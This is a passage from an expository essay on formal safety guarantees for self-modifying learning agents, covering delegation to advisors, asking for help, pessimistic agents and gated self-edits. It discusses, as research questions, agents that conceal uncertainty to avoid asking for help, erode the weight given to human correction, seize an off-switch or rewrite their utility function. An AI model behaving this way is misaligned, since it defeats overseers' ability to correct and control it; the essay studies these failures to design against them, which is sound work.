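Kosoy also sketched a more careful version of the assumption. It uses a series of learning algorithms A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each more powerful than the last. A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step and runs for T₀ steps, few enough that ε₀ × T₀ is far below 1. A₁ then starts with everything A₀ observed, which keeps its rate below ε₁. Each algorithm makes the next layer of the world safe enough to explore.

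The total risk is at most the sum of the terms εᵢ × Tᵢ. If A₀ runs for 10,000 steps with a one-in-a-million risk per step, it contributes 1%. If each later algorithm contributes half as much as the one before, the total is at most 2%, even for an infinite series. A series of ever more powerful successors could therefore have a bounded total risk, as Yudkowsky wanted, but only if what each successor learns reveals the dangers the next one will face.

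Kosoy saw two difficulties with assumptions of this type. One is that they may rule out almost nothing. For any learnable class, the learning algorithm itself can serve as the starting policy that rarely falls into traps, so the assumption excludes no learnable class unless it also restricts the starting policy, for example by limiting its computing power.

Whether an action is a trap also depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. In the two-button example, the agent faces two possible environments and has a regret of about one half or more in one of them. If a fair coin inside the world instead decides which button leads to heaven, there is only one environment, and an agent following the best policy would also have to guess. A wrong guess then involves no regret, as with the cracked pipe whose location counted as chance. There is no longer a trap, although the agent still has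 an even chance of going to hell.

In 2023 Kosoy proposed the expanding safety envelope, another way to make gradual exploration precise. The agent starts with at least one action it knows to be safe in every state it can reach by safe actions. Exploring these actions may reveal other safe ones, which may reveal still more. The theorem would compare the agent only with the best policy that uses actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way.

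If the pump program can't establish by safe exploration that the draft is safe, it can refuse the draft and keep its old code with no regret under this comparison. The lower limit of 0.25 no longer applies, but the program isn't guaranteed to find a better successor. Kosoy expects that an agent with a rich prior can discover safe actions only approximately. If the agent also sometimes tries risky actions, she thinks guaranteeing any sort of optimality is probably intractable.

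## Handing dangerous choices to an advisor

If one of two buttons leads to a trap and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no agent can learn the right choice alone. An agent can still choose correctly if it can ask someone who knows which button is safe. Kosoy turned this idea into a theorem in 2019 and called the approach delegative reinforcement learning. Her agent can hand any single choice to an advisor, watch what the advisor does and learn from it. If the advisor meets certain conditions, the agent achieves low regret over a single life in an environment with traps, and it asks for help on a vanishing share of its steps.

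### What the advisor must do

At each step the agent either takes an ordinary action or delegates the choice of one to the advisor. The action has the same effect either way. After delegating, the agent sees the advisor's action and the new state. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent knows the reward in each.

The agent does not know where its actions lead. It starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis combines a rule for how the environment responds to actions with a rule for how the advisor behaves. Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane" under every hypothesis, which means that in every state:

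1. The advisor never takes an action that lowers the value still attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
2. With probability greater than ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal for long-term planning.

The second condition is weak. If none of the bird's levers is dangerous, even an advisor who presses them at random is sane, provided that ε is below one divided by the number of levers. With two levers that yield an average of 0.9 and 0.5 seeds per press, this advisor gets 0.2 fewer seeds per press on average than the best possible policy, and so does an agent that always delegates. The theorem compares the agent with that best policy, so the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

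The first condition is much stronger because it allows no exceptions. If the advisor takes an action in some state, that action cannot be a trap there, so the agent can learn about dangers without exposing itself to them.

### How the agent decides whether to ask

The designers first choose an interval length T and a small probability threshold η. The agent gives all N hypotheses equal probability and then follows these steps:

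1. At the start of each interval of T steps, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current beliefs, and adopt a policy that is optimal for it in the long term.
2. At each step, check the action this policy recommends. If the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, take it. Otherwise delegate.
3. Update the probabilities using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
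4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η. If this removes the hypothesis drawn for the interval, then until the interval ends take any action that the advisor might take under all the remaining hypotheses, or delegate if there is none.

Suppose the pump program has to open valve A or valve B, but one of them is cracked, and opening that one would permanently ruin the network. The program samples the hypothesis "A is cracked" and plans to open B. A sane advisor would never open B if it were cracked, so the program delegates the choice to the advisor. The advisor opens B, so the program rules out the hypothesis that B is cracked and opens B itself from then on.

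Step 4 lets the agent take calculated risks, since a far-fetched hypothesis would otherwise keep blocking useful actions. But the agent may discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy proves that the probability of this ever happening, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most η(N − 1). While the true hypothesis remains, the agent takes only actions that the advisor might take, so it enters no trap. The η(N − 1) bound holds for the agent's whole lifetime, whereas the limit on fatal actions that follows from low regret alone weakens with each effective horizon.

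### The two bounds

The agent delegates only when the advisor's response will be informative. Suppose it delegates after drawing a hypothesis under which the advisor takes the planned action with probability above ε. It does so because the advisor would never take that action under some other hypothesis. If the advisor takes the action, that rules out the other hypothesis, and if not, that is evidence against the one the agent drew. Kosoy shows that each delegation reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least about ηε in expectation. Since the initial uncertainty is ln N, the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

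A smaller η makes the agent less likely to discard the truth but means more delegations. Longer intervals reduce the loss from recoverable mistakes but keep the agent longer on a policy for the wrong hypothesis. To balance these effects, Kosoy makes η proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The policy is therefore tuned to a known horizon and gives no anytime guarantee. For every hypothesis,

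regret ≤ C × Ξ × (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1))^(1/4).

Here A is the number of actions and C is a constant that Kosoy does not specify. The quantity t measures how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses. For the number of delegations she proves that

probability of more than K delegations ≤ C × (Ξ × (1 − γ)^(1/4) + M/K), where M = (N⁶ × (ln N)³ × (1/ε + A)³/(1 − γ))^(1/4).

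The typical number of delegations therefore grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the effective horizon becomes 16 times longer, the bound on regret halves and M doubles.

Suppose the pump program has 10 hypotheses and 4 actions, with ε = 0.1, t = 10 and C = 1. Then Ξ⁴ is 10⁶ × 2.303 × 14 × 11, or about 355 million, and Ξ is about 137. For a regret of at most 0.1, the effective horizon must be at least Ξ⁴/0.1⁴, or about 3.5 trillion steps. M is then about 587,000, so the probability of more than 5.9 million delegations is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

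| Regret that the bound guarantees | Effective horizon needed | At one decision a minute | Delegations, exceeded with probability at most 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 trillion steps | 6.7 million years | 5.9 million |
| 0.01 | 35 quadrillion steps | 67 billion years | 31 million |

The horizon needed grows with the fourth power of C, so if C is 3, every horizon in the table is 81 times longer. Using 20 hypotheses instead of 10 makes each horizon 83 times longer.

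The protection against traps becomes useful much sooner. In the first row of the table, Kosoy's formulas give an η of 0.001 and intervals of 1,100 steps. The agent's chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis is then at most 0.9% averaged over the ten hypotheses, and so at most 9% under any one of them. For an idealized agent that never discards the true hypothesis, her proof also limits the expected number of delegations to about 61,000, averaged over the hypotheses. The figure of 5.9 million is about 100 times larger because it has to hold for each hypothesis separately and with a stated probability.

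Neither the 0.9% nor the 61,000 depends on the horizon, so designers who mainly want to avoid traps could set η to 0.001 for a horizon of any length. The pump program would then need an expected 61,000 answers from its advisor, or six weeks of continuous work at one answer a minute. It would be unlikely ever to wreck the network, even if millions of years passed before it was guaranteed to run the pumps well.

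### Letting an advisor approve new code

A harmful change to the agent's own code is a trap, so delegation should protect against it too. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), which announced the theorem, makes this point. In the protocol that Kosoy sketched in 2018, the agent proposes changes with written explanations, and the advisor accepts or rejects them.

Writing an explanation is also an action, so the agent may use only explanations that the advisor might have written. Kosoy would have the agent sample from these. This seems important because an agent that searched them for the most persuasive one might find one with a mistake that the advisor could have made honestly and would not notice.

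Suppose the pump program assigns probability 0.5 to a draft of new code being good. A sane advisor accepts a good draft with probability 0.1 each time the program submits it, and never accepts a bad one. One acceptance therefore shows that the draft is good, but a refusal is only weak evidence that it is bad, since the advisor also refuses good drafts nine times in ten. The probability that the draft is good falls below 0.001 only after 66 refusals in a row.

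A sane advisor can thus be very cautious, but can't refuse every draft if one of them would be a lasting improvement. An advisor who accepts one bad draft in a thousand is not sane, and would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 1,000 bad drafts. Such a mistake would install a bad successor and also mislead the program. Under every hypothesis in which the draft is harmful, the advisor had no chance of accepting it, so the program would rule out all of these hypotheses, including the true one. Any copy of its old code still running would then treat the same change as safe.

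Leaving dangerous choices to an advisor brings back much of the original problem. A successor worth having will do things its advisor cannot foresee, so the Vingean principle requires the advisor to judge it by abstract reasoning. The advisor could ask for a proof about the successor's actions, look for a regret bound on its learning algorithm, or compare expected utilities. Delegation gives the agent the advisor's judgement without the designers having to write it down as axioms or as a prior, but it does not give the advisor any better reason to trust the successor.

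Kosoy thinks some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent without prior knowledge cannot be sure of avoiding traps. In her earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, she argues that a designer can reasonably ask only that the AI do as well as possible relative to what the designer knows.

The essay includes a theorem that allows the advisor to be uncertain about the environment, provided that the agent is right to treat the advisor's beliefs as calibrated, meaning that things the advisor considers 90% likely turn out to be true nine times in ten. As the agent's horizon grows, its expected utility approaches the highest attainable, as judged by the advisor's beliefs. The calibration assumption is more realistic but gives less protection. In the earlier example of a rewrite that lowers the pressure at night, an advisor who was 95% sure that the pipes were sound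 would accept the rewrite, and the agent would be right by this standard to go along with it, even though dirty water would get in if the pipes were cracked.

The essay's other assumptions are strong. The agent cannot see the rewards, so it must infer them from the advisor's choices. The advisor may enter a trap, but only with a probability that falls rapidly as the horizon grows, and must otherwise favour better actions over worse ones. The agent also delegates much more often, on the order of the effective horizon to the power 2/3, compared with the power 1/4 in the 2019 theorem.

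### Objections to relying on an advisor

A reader of Kosoy's 2018 agenda asked why anyone should expect an advisor to avoid every catastrophe and sometimes act optimally, since this would require a good understanding of the AI's plans. Kosoy thought people might well act sanely on their own but not when they take over from an AI halfway through a plan. Even if the AI had behaved exactly as the advisor would have, it could have reasons the advisor cannot see, and the advisor would then be unable to continue the plan.

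Kosoy's solution was a diary, in which the advisor writes down as much of the reasoning behind each decision as possible. The AI imitates this habit, so it has to keep one too. The reader gave the example of an AI that starts to build a nuclear reactor but whose advisor knows nothing about reactors. Kosoy replied that the advisor would never build one without first seeing an explanation, so the AI wouldn't either. The reader thought this amounted to requiring that the AI be transparent. Kosoy agreed that it could be described that way, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the rules of delegation instead of from a separate technique. She had not analysed the diary formally.

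The diary restricts the agent to successors whose improvements an advisor could come to understand. If the millionth successor works on principles that no human can follow, the advisor has to either refuse it or approve it without understanding it. The agent could still explain the principles gradually, but each step would need an explanation that the advisor might have written.

The theorem also assumes that delegating has no side effects. But a real advisor remembers being asked, and someone who has answered 60,000 questions about valves may answer the next one carelessly. Kosoy acknowledged that the assumption would hold exactly only in special cases, such as when the agent and advisor are both programs running inside an encrypted computation. She hoped to handle side effects with incomplete models, which leave some features of the environment unspecified.

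The advisor also has to be ready to act at every step, which is hard when the steps are short. If the pump program acts once a second, the designers could let the advisor choose a plan for a whole minute at a time. But with 4 possible actions each second, there are 4⁶⁰ such plans, about 10³⁶. Each plan counts as one action, and the horizon needed for a given regret bound grows in proportion to the number of actions. Kosoy wanted a better way to schedule handovers. Speed matters less for self-modification, because the pump program can keep its old code while the advisor spends a month on a draft.

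Short tests cannot resolve some uncertainties, and for these the agent depends on the advisor's beliefs about what will happen in the long run. Kosoy accepted this dependence. She also called an earlier form of the sanity condition unrealistic for humans and unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes, because it requires the advisor to already be able to avoid every catastrophe. MIRI mentions a variant in which the agent can deal with catastrophes that its advisor could not. Another variant, under further assumptions, prevents tampering with the agent's rewards or the advice it receives.

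The theorem does not seem to be limited to ergodic environments, in which an agent can get from any state to any other, though a commenter on an earlier version thought it was. The proof sets aside all states that are unreachable from the starting state, and the commenter pointed out that this might leave only one state. But no policy ever visits the excluded states, so leaving them out changes nothing. The proof keeps traps, which an agent can reach from the start but cannot get back from.

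### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's theorem covers a finite number of hypotheses about a finite number of states. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues allow infinitely many states, since an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Their agent can ask an advisor, whom they call a mentor, what to do in the current state. It needs no prior over environments, but it must know a class of policies that includes the advisor's.

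To learn anything from an answer, the agent has to apply it to other states. Plaut and colleagues represent each state as a point in a space with n dimensions and assume local generalization. If s is the present state and s′ an earlier one, then in state s

|value of the advisor's action for s − value of the advisor's action for s′| ≤ L × distance between s and s′,

where L is a constant. In the part of their proof that deals with catastrophe, "value" means the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step.

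The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the advisor would do. It then looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked the advisor and the advisor took the predicted action. If that state differs from the current one by more than a set threshold, the agent asks the advisor and copies the advisor's action. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. The agent also asks at random on a small share of steps to improve its predictions.

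A wrong prediction in a familiar state therefore adds at most L times the threshold to the risk. Plaut and colleagues set the threshold to T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is now the total number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions, so the total extra risk is about

T^(1/(2n+2)) × T^(−1/(n+1)) = T^(−1/(2n+2)).

With one dimension and 100 million steps, there are 100 wrong predictions, each with a risk of 0.0001, for a total risk of 1%. The agent asks the advisor about a million times, on 1% of its steps.

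Plaut and colleagues then show that an agent with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as its advisor, even if some actions are irreversible. Its total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on extra risk, so it grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This rate is sublinear, but barely so when the number of dimensions, n, is large. By the same rough calculation, the agent's rate of asking for help falls to 1% of steps after 10¹² steps with two dimensions, and after 10⁴⁴ steps with ten.

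Unlike Kosoy's advisor, this one may make fatal mistakes, because Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the advisor and not against the best policy. An agent that installs a bad successor therefore has no regret if the advisor would have approved it. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible result even with a mediocre advisor, but her guarantee applies only if the advisor has no chance of ever entering a trap.

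Both approaches need some restriction on the advisor's behaviour. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper obtains a positive result when the advisor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if there were no danger. Plaut and colleagues note that even such a class isn't enough without local generalization.

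Local generalization is harder to justify for programs than for physical situations. Two drafts of the pump program may differ by one character, yet one may open a valve that the other closes. Plaut and colleagues answer a similar worry with a medical example. If the risk of cancer rose sharply for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, a good representation would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. A good representation of code would have to place two programs close together only if they behave alike in every way that matters. Anyone who could construct it would already know a great deal about which successors to trust. The agent needs only the distance to the most similar earlier case, not the whole representation, but the theorem requires it to compute that distance perfectly.

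Experiments suggest that recognizing unfamiliar situations is difficult even in a simple game. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the coin was moved to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let the agent hand control to an expert. Two sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than handing over at random. One of the two best methods handed over with a fixed probability at each step, so the agent was more likely to get help the longer it took to finish. Plaut points out that this rule works only because running to the wall does no harm.

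An agent might also deliberately avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably conceal its uncertainty, and he does not intend the method to catch such an agent after deployment. He wants designers to train agents to be uncertain about their objective, so that asking for help is in their interest. In a chain of successors, each new agent would also need to keep that uncertainty.

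### Pessimism and safe fallbacks

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent, from 2020, combines an advisor with cautious planning. The agent keeps a set of its most probable models of the world and picks the policy with the highest worst-case utility across them. In the example with the cracked pipes, the worst-case utility is 0.20 for the rewrite and 0.90 for the present code. If the set includes the model with cracked pipes, the pessimistic program keeps its present code, although the rewrite has the higher expected utility.

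Pessimism discourages exploration, so at some steps the agent lets a mentor act instead. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of this tends to zero, and that the agent's policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's. They also prove, under an assumption about the class of models, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause any unprecedented event of the kind its designers worry about, even one they cannot describe precisely. Installing a new type of successor would often be unprecedented, so a very pessimistic agent would leave the first installation to its mentor, who would have to decide without the agent's help whether the successor was safe.

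Plaut and colleagues class the reward guarantees in this line of work among those that don't count earlier disasters against the agent. Protection against disaster therefore has to come from the separate theorem about unprecedented events.

Without an advisor, the agent can still fall back on a policy it knows to be safe. Kosoy's expanding safety envelope takes this approach, with the agent gradually discovering new safe actions by taking known safe ones, but it does not yet have a full theorem. Liaw and Plaut proved a related result in 2026 for an agent that has already learned a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step, the agent either follows this policy or abstains by using a safe fallback that earns nothing. If it abstains, it does not find out what the policy would have earned.

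The proof assumes that the reward for following the policy changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in a fully familiar situation and can fall by at most 1 for each unit of distance from it. Following the policy then cannot lose anything at a distance of up to 0.5, and can lose at most 0.1 at a distance of 0.6. An agent with a long future can risk that small loss to find out whether the policy works there. It therefore explores a region around what it knows, abstains outside it, and stops using the policy wherever the results are bad. The region it can explore grows with the horizon. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's regret is sublinear compared with the best possible choices.

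For the pump program, abstaining could mean keeping its old code, and a draft that differs only slightly from that code would count as nearly familiar. But the theorem also assumes that each situation is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so a mistake may be very harmful but does not affect later situations. Installing a successor affects every later situation, because the successor then decides what to install next.

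## Whether the guarantee survives a change to the algorithm

A regret bound is proved for one algorithm and assumes that the agent keeps running it unchanged. Suppose the bird follows the confidence rule for its two levers, but after trying each lever once it deletes the margin for uncertainty from the score. From then on it presses whichever lever has the better average so far. If A failed on its trial and B paid, the bird will always press B, because A's average stays at zero and B's can never fall that low. Its expected loss after a million presses is at least about 20,000, as it is for the bird that tries each lever once and then sticks, whereas the limit for the unaltered rule is 210. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this bird because the bird has changed its algorithm.

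In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) point out that regret guarantees in general assume a specified update rule and a specified set of hypotheses. They describe a learner that responds to both task reward and human correction. If the learner's edits to itself shrink the weight on correction towards zero, it can keep improving at its task and passing its tests while correction changes it less and less. This can happen even if the learner has no goal of resisting its designers.

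If a theorem includes rewriting among the agent's actions, a harmful rewrite counts towards regret like any other mistake. Otherwise, the theorem gives no protection against rewrites. Researchers can therefore either include rewriting in the theorem or prevent rewrites to the part of the agent that the theorem covers.

### A rewrite as a state with no exit

Kosoy's 2018 proposal treats a rewrite as a move into a state the agent cannot leave. The reward in that state, W, is the expected utility of the world without the original agent. If the best policy could still obtain V by keeping the old code for now, a rewrite loses about V − W. If the agent's regret is at most r, the probability of an early rewrite that loses at least v is at most r/v, the same bound as for any other fatal action.

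W has to account for everything the successor does, including rewriting itself. Suppose the pump program's present code yields a utility of 0.8, and a draft would yield 0.9 for as long as it stays in control. If there is a 5% chance that the draft soon installs a third version that ruins the network, for a utility of 0, W is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the switch is right. If the chance is 15%, W is 0.765 and the switch is a mistake. A bound on the old code's regret can therefore cover a long chain of rewrites, but only if the agent's hypotheses give an accurate value of W for the whole chain.

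Kosoy's delegation theorem assumes that the agent knows the reward in every state, so it would have to know W in advance. Designers can avoid this by including several final states with known rewards, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, and leaving the agent uncertain about which of them a given draft leads to. The agent still cannot find out by trying the draft, because it cannot return from a final state, so it has to learn from an advisor or by studying the draft.

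The original utility function also has to be the one that measures W. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that an agent has an incentive to modify itself if it is built to maximize its utility at each step, as measured by the utility function it has at that step. The pump program, for example, could change its utility function to return 1 whatever the state of the water. An agent that takes the effects of self-modification into account and judges the future by its current utility function will not modify itself.

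*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reaches a similar result for a policy that, after every history, outputs an action and the policy to use next. With unlimited computing power, the optimal policy of this type never switches to another if it switches only for a strict gain. Both results concern agents that already act optimally, and the 2016 paper also assumes that the agent knows how its actions would modify it. A learning agent does not already act optimally or know how its actions would modify it.

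### All possible versions as players in a game

Kosoy's other model, the game between all possible versions of the agent, continues past the first rewrite. The agent hands control to another player when it rewrites its code, so a guarantee for the players as a team would cover any number of successive rewrites.

In general, the players want different things. For example, a version that values only water pressure might undo the work of versions that also value clean water once it is in control. If every change of goal counts as a trap, handing control to a version with another goal ends the game with a loss, so all the players who can still take part have the same utility function. The game is then cooperative, because no player can gain at another's expense, and the regret formula can use the team's expected utility.

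Players with a common goal can still get stuck on a poor joint policy. Suppose the old version of the pump program writes its logs in format A or B, and its successor can learn to read either. The utility is 0.6 if both use A, 1 if both use B and 0 if they differ. When both use A, neither can gain by changing alone, so each has zero regret given what the other does, but their utility is 0.4 below the best possible. The successor never learns to read format B because it never sees a log written in it.

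A useful theorem would have to show that the team approaches the best joint policy, but Kosoy's agenda contains no such theorem. The theorem would also have to account for how little time each version gets. If each of a billion versions needed 1,000 steps to learn the environment on its own, the team would take a trillion steps to learn it. Each version must therefore pass on what it has learned, and the proof must show that the next version uses it correctly. The agent also needs a way to recognize a change of goal before it happens, such as an advisor's approval, because it cannot safely learn about traps by falling into them.

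Counting every change of goal as a trap has a drawback too, because some changes are repairs. If the designers forgot to include water quality in the utility function, a corrected version would have a different goal, so under this model the agent has a reason to avoid the correction. The designers could instead define the goal as something the agent must learn from its advisor, so that a correction would be new evidence about the same goal.

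### A learning rule that stays fixed

The most direct way to keep a theorem valid is to fix the learning rule and let only what it learns change. The commenter who tentatively classed Kosoy's work with theories of this type was recommending the approach to Abram Demski. The commenter thought that research on unrestricted self-improvement is much harder, and that if one level of the design stays fixed, it might be easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI ends up with desirable properties. The learning rule would have to be general enough for the AI to become very powerful. The commenter thought present-day deep learning clearly fits this description.

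Demski was more pessimistic, arguing that if designers don't know what algorithms a system has learned, they can't rule out inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the system converges to isn't enough either, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge. The commenter replied that a good guarantee for the whole system would imply that any misaligned parts were too limited to improve themselves, but did not expect anyone to work out how to get such guarantees within two decades.

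At least in principle, a regret bound answers Demski's first point, because it limits the loss from everything the algorithm does, whatever has developed inside it. If the pump program learns a planning routine with aims of its own and the routine wrecks the network, the damage counts towards regret. His second point is harder to answer. In the earlier example, UCRL2's bound allows any behaviour for the first 4.7 billion steps, so an inner agent could do a lot of harm without violating it.

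A fixed rule also does not ensure that an agent can keep learning from new experience. Wang and colleagues note that deep networks can gradually lose this ability even when they do not modify themselves. A strong enough regret bound would rule this out in the environments it covers. But Kosoy says researchers understand deep learning too poorly to prove much about algorithms such as deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of actions.

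### Learning how to learn

An agent with a fixed learning rule could still improve itself considerably by learning better ways to learn, which is what Kosoy wants from her metacognitive agents. At first, such an agent takes seriously many mathematically impossible worlds, in which the programs on its internal computer give outputs they could never give. It can rule these worlds out as it learns.

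A regret bound for this agent needs a suitable standard of comparison. Kosoy compares the agent with policies that begin uncertain about what programs output but may run them to find out. Suppose a valve opens only when someone enters a code that takes an hour to compute from a known formula. The best of these policies spends an hour computing the code and then opens the valve. A policy that never uses the internal computer can only guess the code, so if the best such policy were the standard, an agent that also guesses would have no regret. A policy that already knows the output of every program opens the valve at once, which no real agent can match. Kosoy's standard demands more of the agent than an ordinary regret bound, but she expects it to remain feasible.

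Her definition of recursive metalearning adds a requirement on the set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis comes with a prior over more detailed versions of itself. For example, "the demand for water repeats in a regular cycle" might come with a prior over the length of the cycle. A program can compute this prior, and the set must then also contain a second hypothesis, which is roughly that the belief this program computes is correct. The second hypothesis may be more complex than the first, but only by a slowly growing amount, such as a polynomial. The regret bound for the whole set therefore also covers learning with the new prior.

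The second hypothesis is self-referential, because it endorses the belief of a program that the agent's hypotheses are themselves about. Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a consistent version of the hypothesis always exists. Löb's theorem stopped the proof-based agent from proving the comparable statement about its theory T. A metacognitive agent does not need such a proof, because it treats the reliability of its prior as a hypothesis that evidence can support or undermine.

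Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the hypothesis exists, but it doesn't show that any agent can learn a rich set of hypotheses that meets the requirement. Even if an agent can, it acquires better priors without changing the algorithm that learns them.

Kosoy has sketched how such an agent might deal with traps. The agent starts with a prior for which the best policy is too hard to compute, as in the example with 100 switches. It then treats the prior's predictions as outputs of programs and studies them on its internal computer. It looks for a simpler description of the world, such as a small set of rules about which actions are safe, and a second algorithm acts on that description. The guarantee would be opportunistic, meaning that the agent can exploit a useful simple description whenever its current beliefs allow one. For the pump program, the agent might discover from simulations that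 a draft never shuts both main valves, but it would not discover a cracked pipe that the simulations leave out.

A successor may also be more complex than any hypothesis its maker holds, which infra-Bayesianism allows for by using partial hypotheses. The pump program might hold the hypothesis that a new controller keeps the pressure above the minimum, while leaving open how it does so. Regret then measures how far the agent falls short of the highest expected utility that any policy could guarantee under the hypothesis, as in a robust bandit. If that guarantee is 0.8 and the agent's regret is at most 0.05, its expected utility is at least 0.75, even though it cannot simulate the controller. The bound does not ensure that the agent gets any of the extra value a much better controller might provide. It also doesn't help if the hypothesis is false, so the program still needs some reason to believe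 that the controller maintains the pressure.

### When growing capacity destroys learnability

An agent that may change its own hypotheses can make itself unable to learn. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, later retitled *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when this happens. They study a learner that labels independent examples from a fixed source. The pump program would be such a learner if it sorted pressure readings into safe and unsafe.

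They measure the capacity of a set of labelling rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Consider all rules of the form "unsafe if the pressure is at least k". They can label a single reading either way, but with two different readings they can never label the lower one unsafe and the higher one safe. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. If a set of rules has VC dimension K and the learner has n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's measured error differs from its true error by at most

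c × √((K + ln(1/δ))/n),

where c is a constant. When K doubles, the learner needs up to twice as many examples for the same accuracy. When K is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every possible source.

Wang and colleagues prove that learnability survives self-modification exactly when all the rules the agent could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version of the agent separately, which was the condition in the first version of the paper, isn't enough. Suppose each version of the pump program contains a single labelling rule, so that its VC dimension is 0. If the program can rewrite itself to contain any rule, the reachable rules together have infinite VC dimension, so a chain of very simple successors can be unlearnable as a whole.

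The paper's agent accepts an edit whenever it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility. Suppose its utility rewards a good fit to the data and adds a small bonus for capacity, and that some available edit always raises the VC dimension by at least 1 without making the fit worse. The agent can then prove that each such edit raises its utility, so it keeps making them until no amount of data guarantees that it learns. Its proofs are correct, but they establish only that utility rises, which doesn't ensure that the agent can still learn.

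The capacity bonus is a strong assumption because it directly rewards the harmful change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine judges a rewrite by expected future reward, so it could not prove the rewrite useful if the damage to later learning outweighed the immediate gain. Wang and colleagues note that an agent without a bonus can also lose the guarantee if nothing limits its capacity.

They propose a Two-Gate rule to prevent this. The designers fix a family of rules with VC dimension at most K before they see the test data, and the agent starts inside this family. Let ε be the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any rule in the family. The agent accepts an edit only if the new version stays inside the family and its measured error is lower by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a margin the designers choose. Since each measurement is off by at most ε,

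new true error ≤ new measured error + ε ≤ old measured error − ε − τ ≤ old true error − τ.

Every accepted edit therefore lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 0.30, the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10 and τ is 0.01, the agent can accept at most 20 edits. The probability that the guarantee fails does not grow with the number of edits, because the limit ε holds for all rules in the family at once. Later tests therefore don't have to become stricter, whereas under an error budget they do. However, every successor must stay within the family that the designers chose, although the designers can choose a larger family when they have more data.

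In a simulation in the paper's first version, a learner that kept expanding its hypotheses ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one that followed the Two-Gate rule. In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues kept the set of rules fixed but let one learner train past a limit. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of a learner that stopped at the limit, 0.915 compared with 0.917, but the gap between its test loss and training loss was 0.058 instead of 0.030. They then gave both learners the same correction, which improved the results by 0.0044 for the learner that had trained longer and by 0.0050 for the other. This difference is much smaller than the reported spread of more than 0.003 in each figure, so the experiment, which the paper presents only as a toy illustration, is weak evidence that further training makes a learner harder to correct.

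The boundary theorem concerns labelling, so it does not give a regret bound for an agent whose actions affect what happens next. The pump program could have a small, learnable set of hypotheses and still be unable to tell a good draft from a bad one before installing it. The Two-Gate guarantee lets the agent rewrite its hypotheses freely within a limit on capacity, but only if the agent cannot change the gate or every permitted change to the gate preserves that limit. The 2026 paper suggests outside approval, hardware restrictions or monitors that the agent cannot alter.

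### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that designers can prove a regret bound for a very capable agent without first solving several unusual problems. One is the ontological crisis, in which an agent's improved model of the world no longer contains the things its goal refers to. Another is that an agent might take control of its off-switch. Such problems hardly appear in existing regret proofs, but Byrnes expects long discussions of them in proofs for much more capable algorithms.

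He asks the reader to suppose that ontological crises are real, that they lead to poor performance, and that only agents with a particular safeguard avoid them. A low regret bound then cannot hold for all agents of the general type, because those without the safeguard perform badly. It can hold only for agents with the safeguard, so anyone proving the bound must refer to the safeguard and explain why it works. Arguing that a regret bound rules out the failure still leaves the hard part, which is proving the bound.

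Kosoy answered with a comparison to cryptography, where a security proof shows that no attack within the model can succeed if a stated mathematical assumption holds. The proof doesn't require a list of attacks. She also uses the unusual failures to check whether her models' assumptions wrongly exclude a problem.

The two positions are partly compatible. A security proof need not list attacks, but it relies on the protocol features that defeat them. The example of the bird that deletes its uncertainty margin shows that self-modification works the same way. No low regret bound can cover every agent that starts with the confidence rule and may edit it, so a proof has to use whatever prevents the harmful edit, such as a fixed rule, a gate or an advisor.

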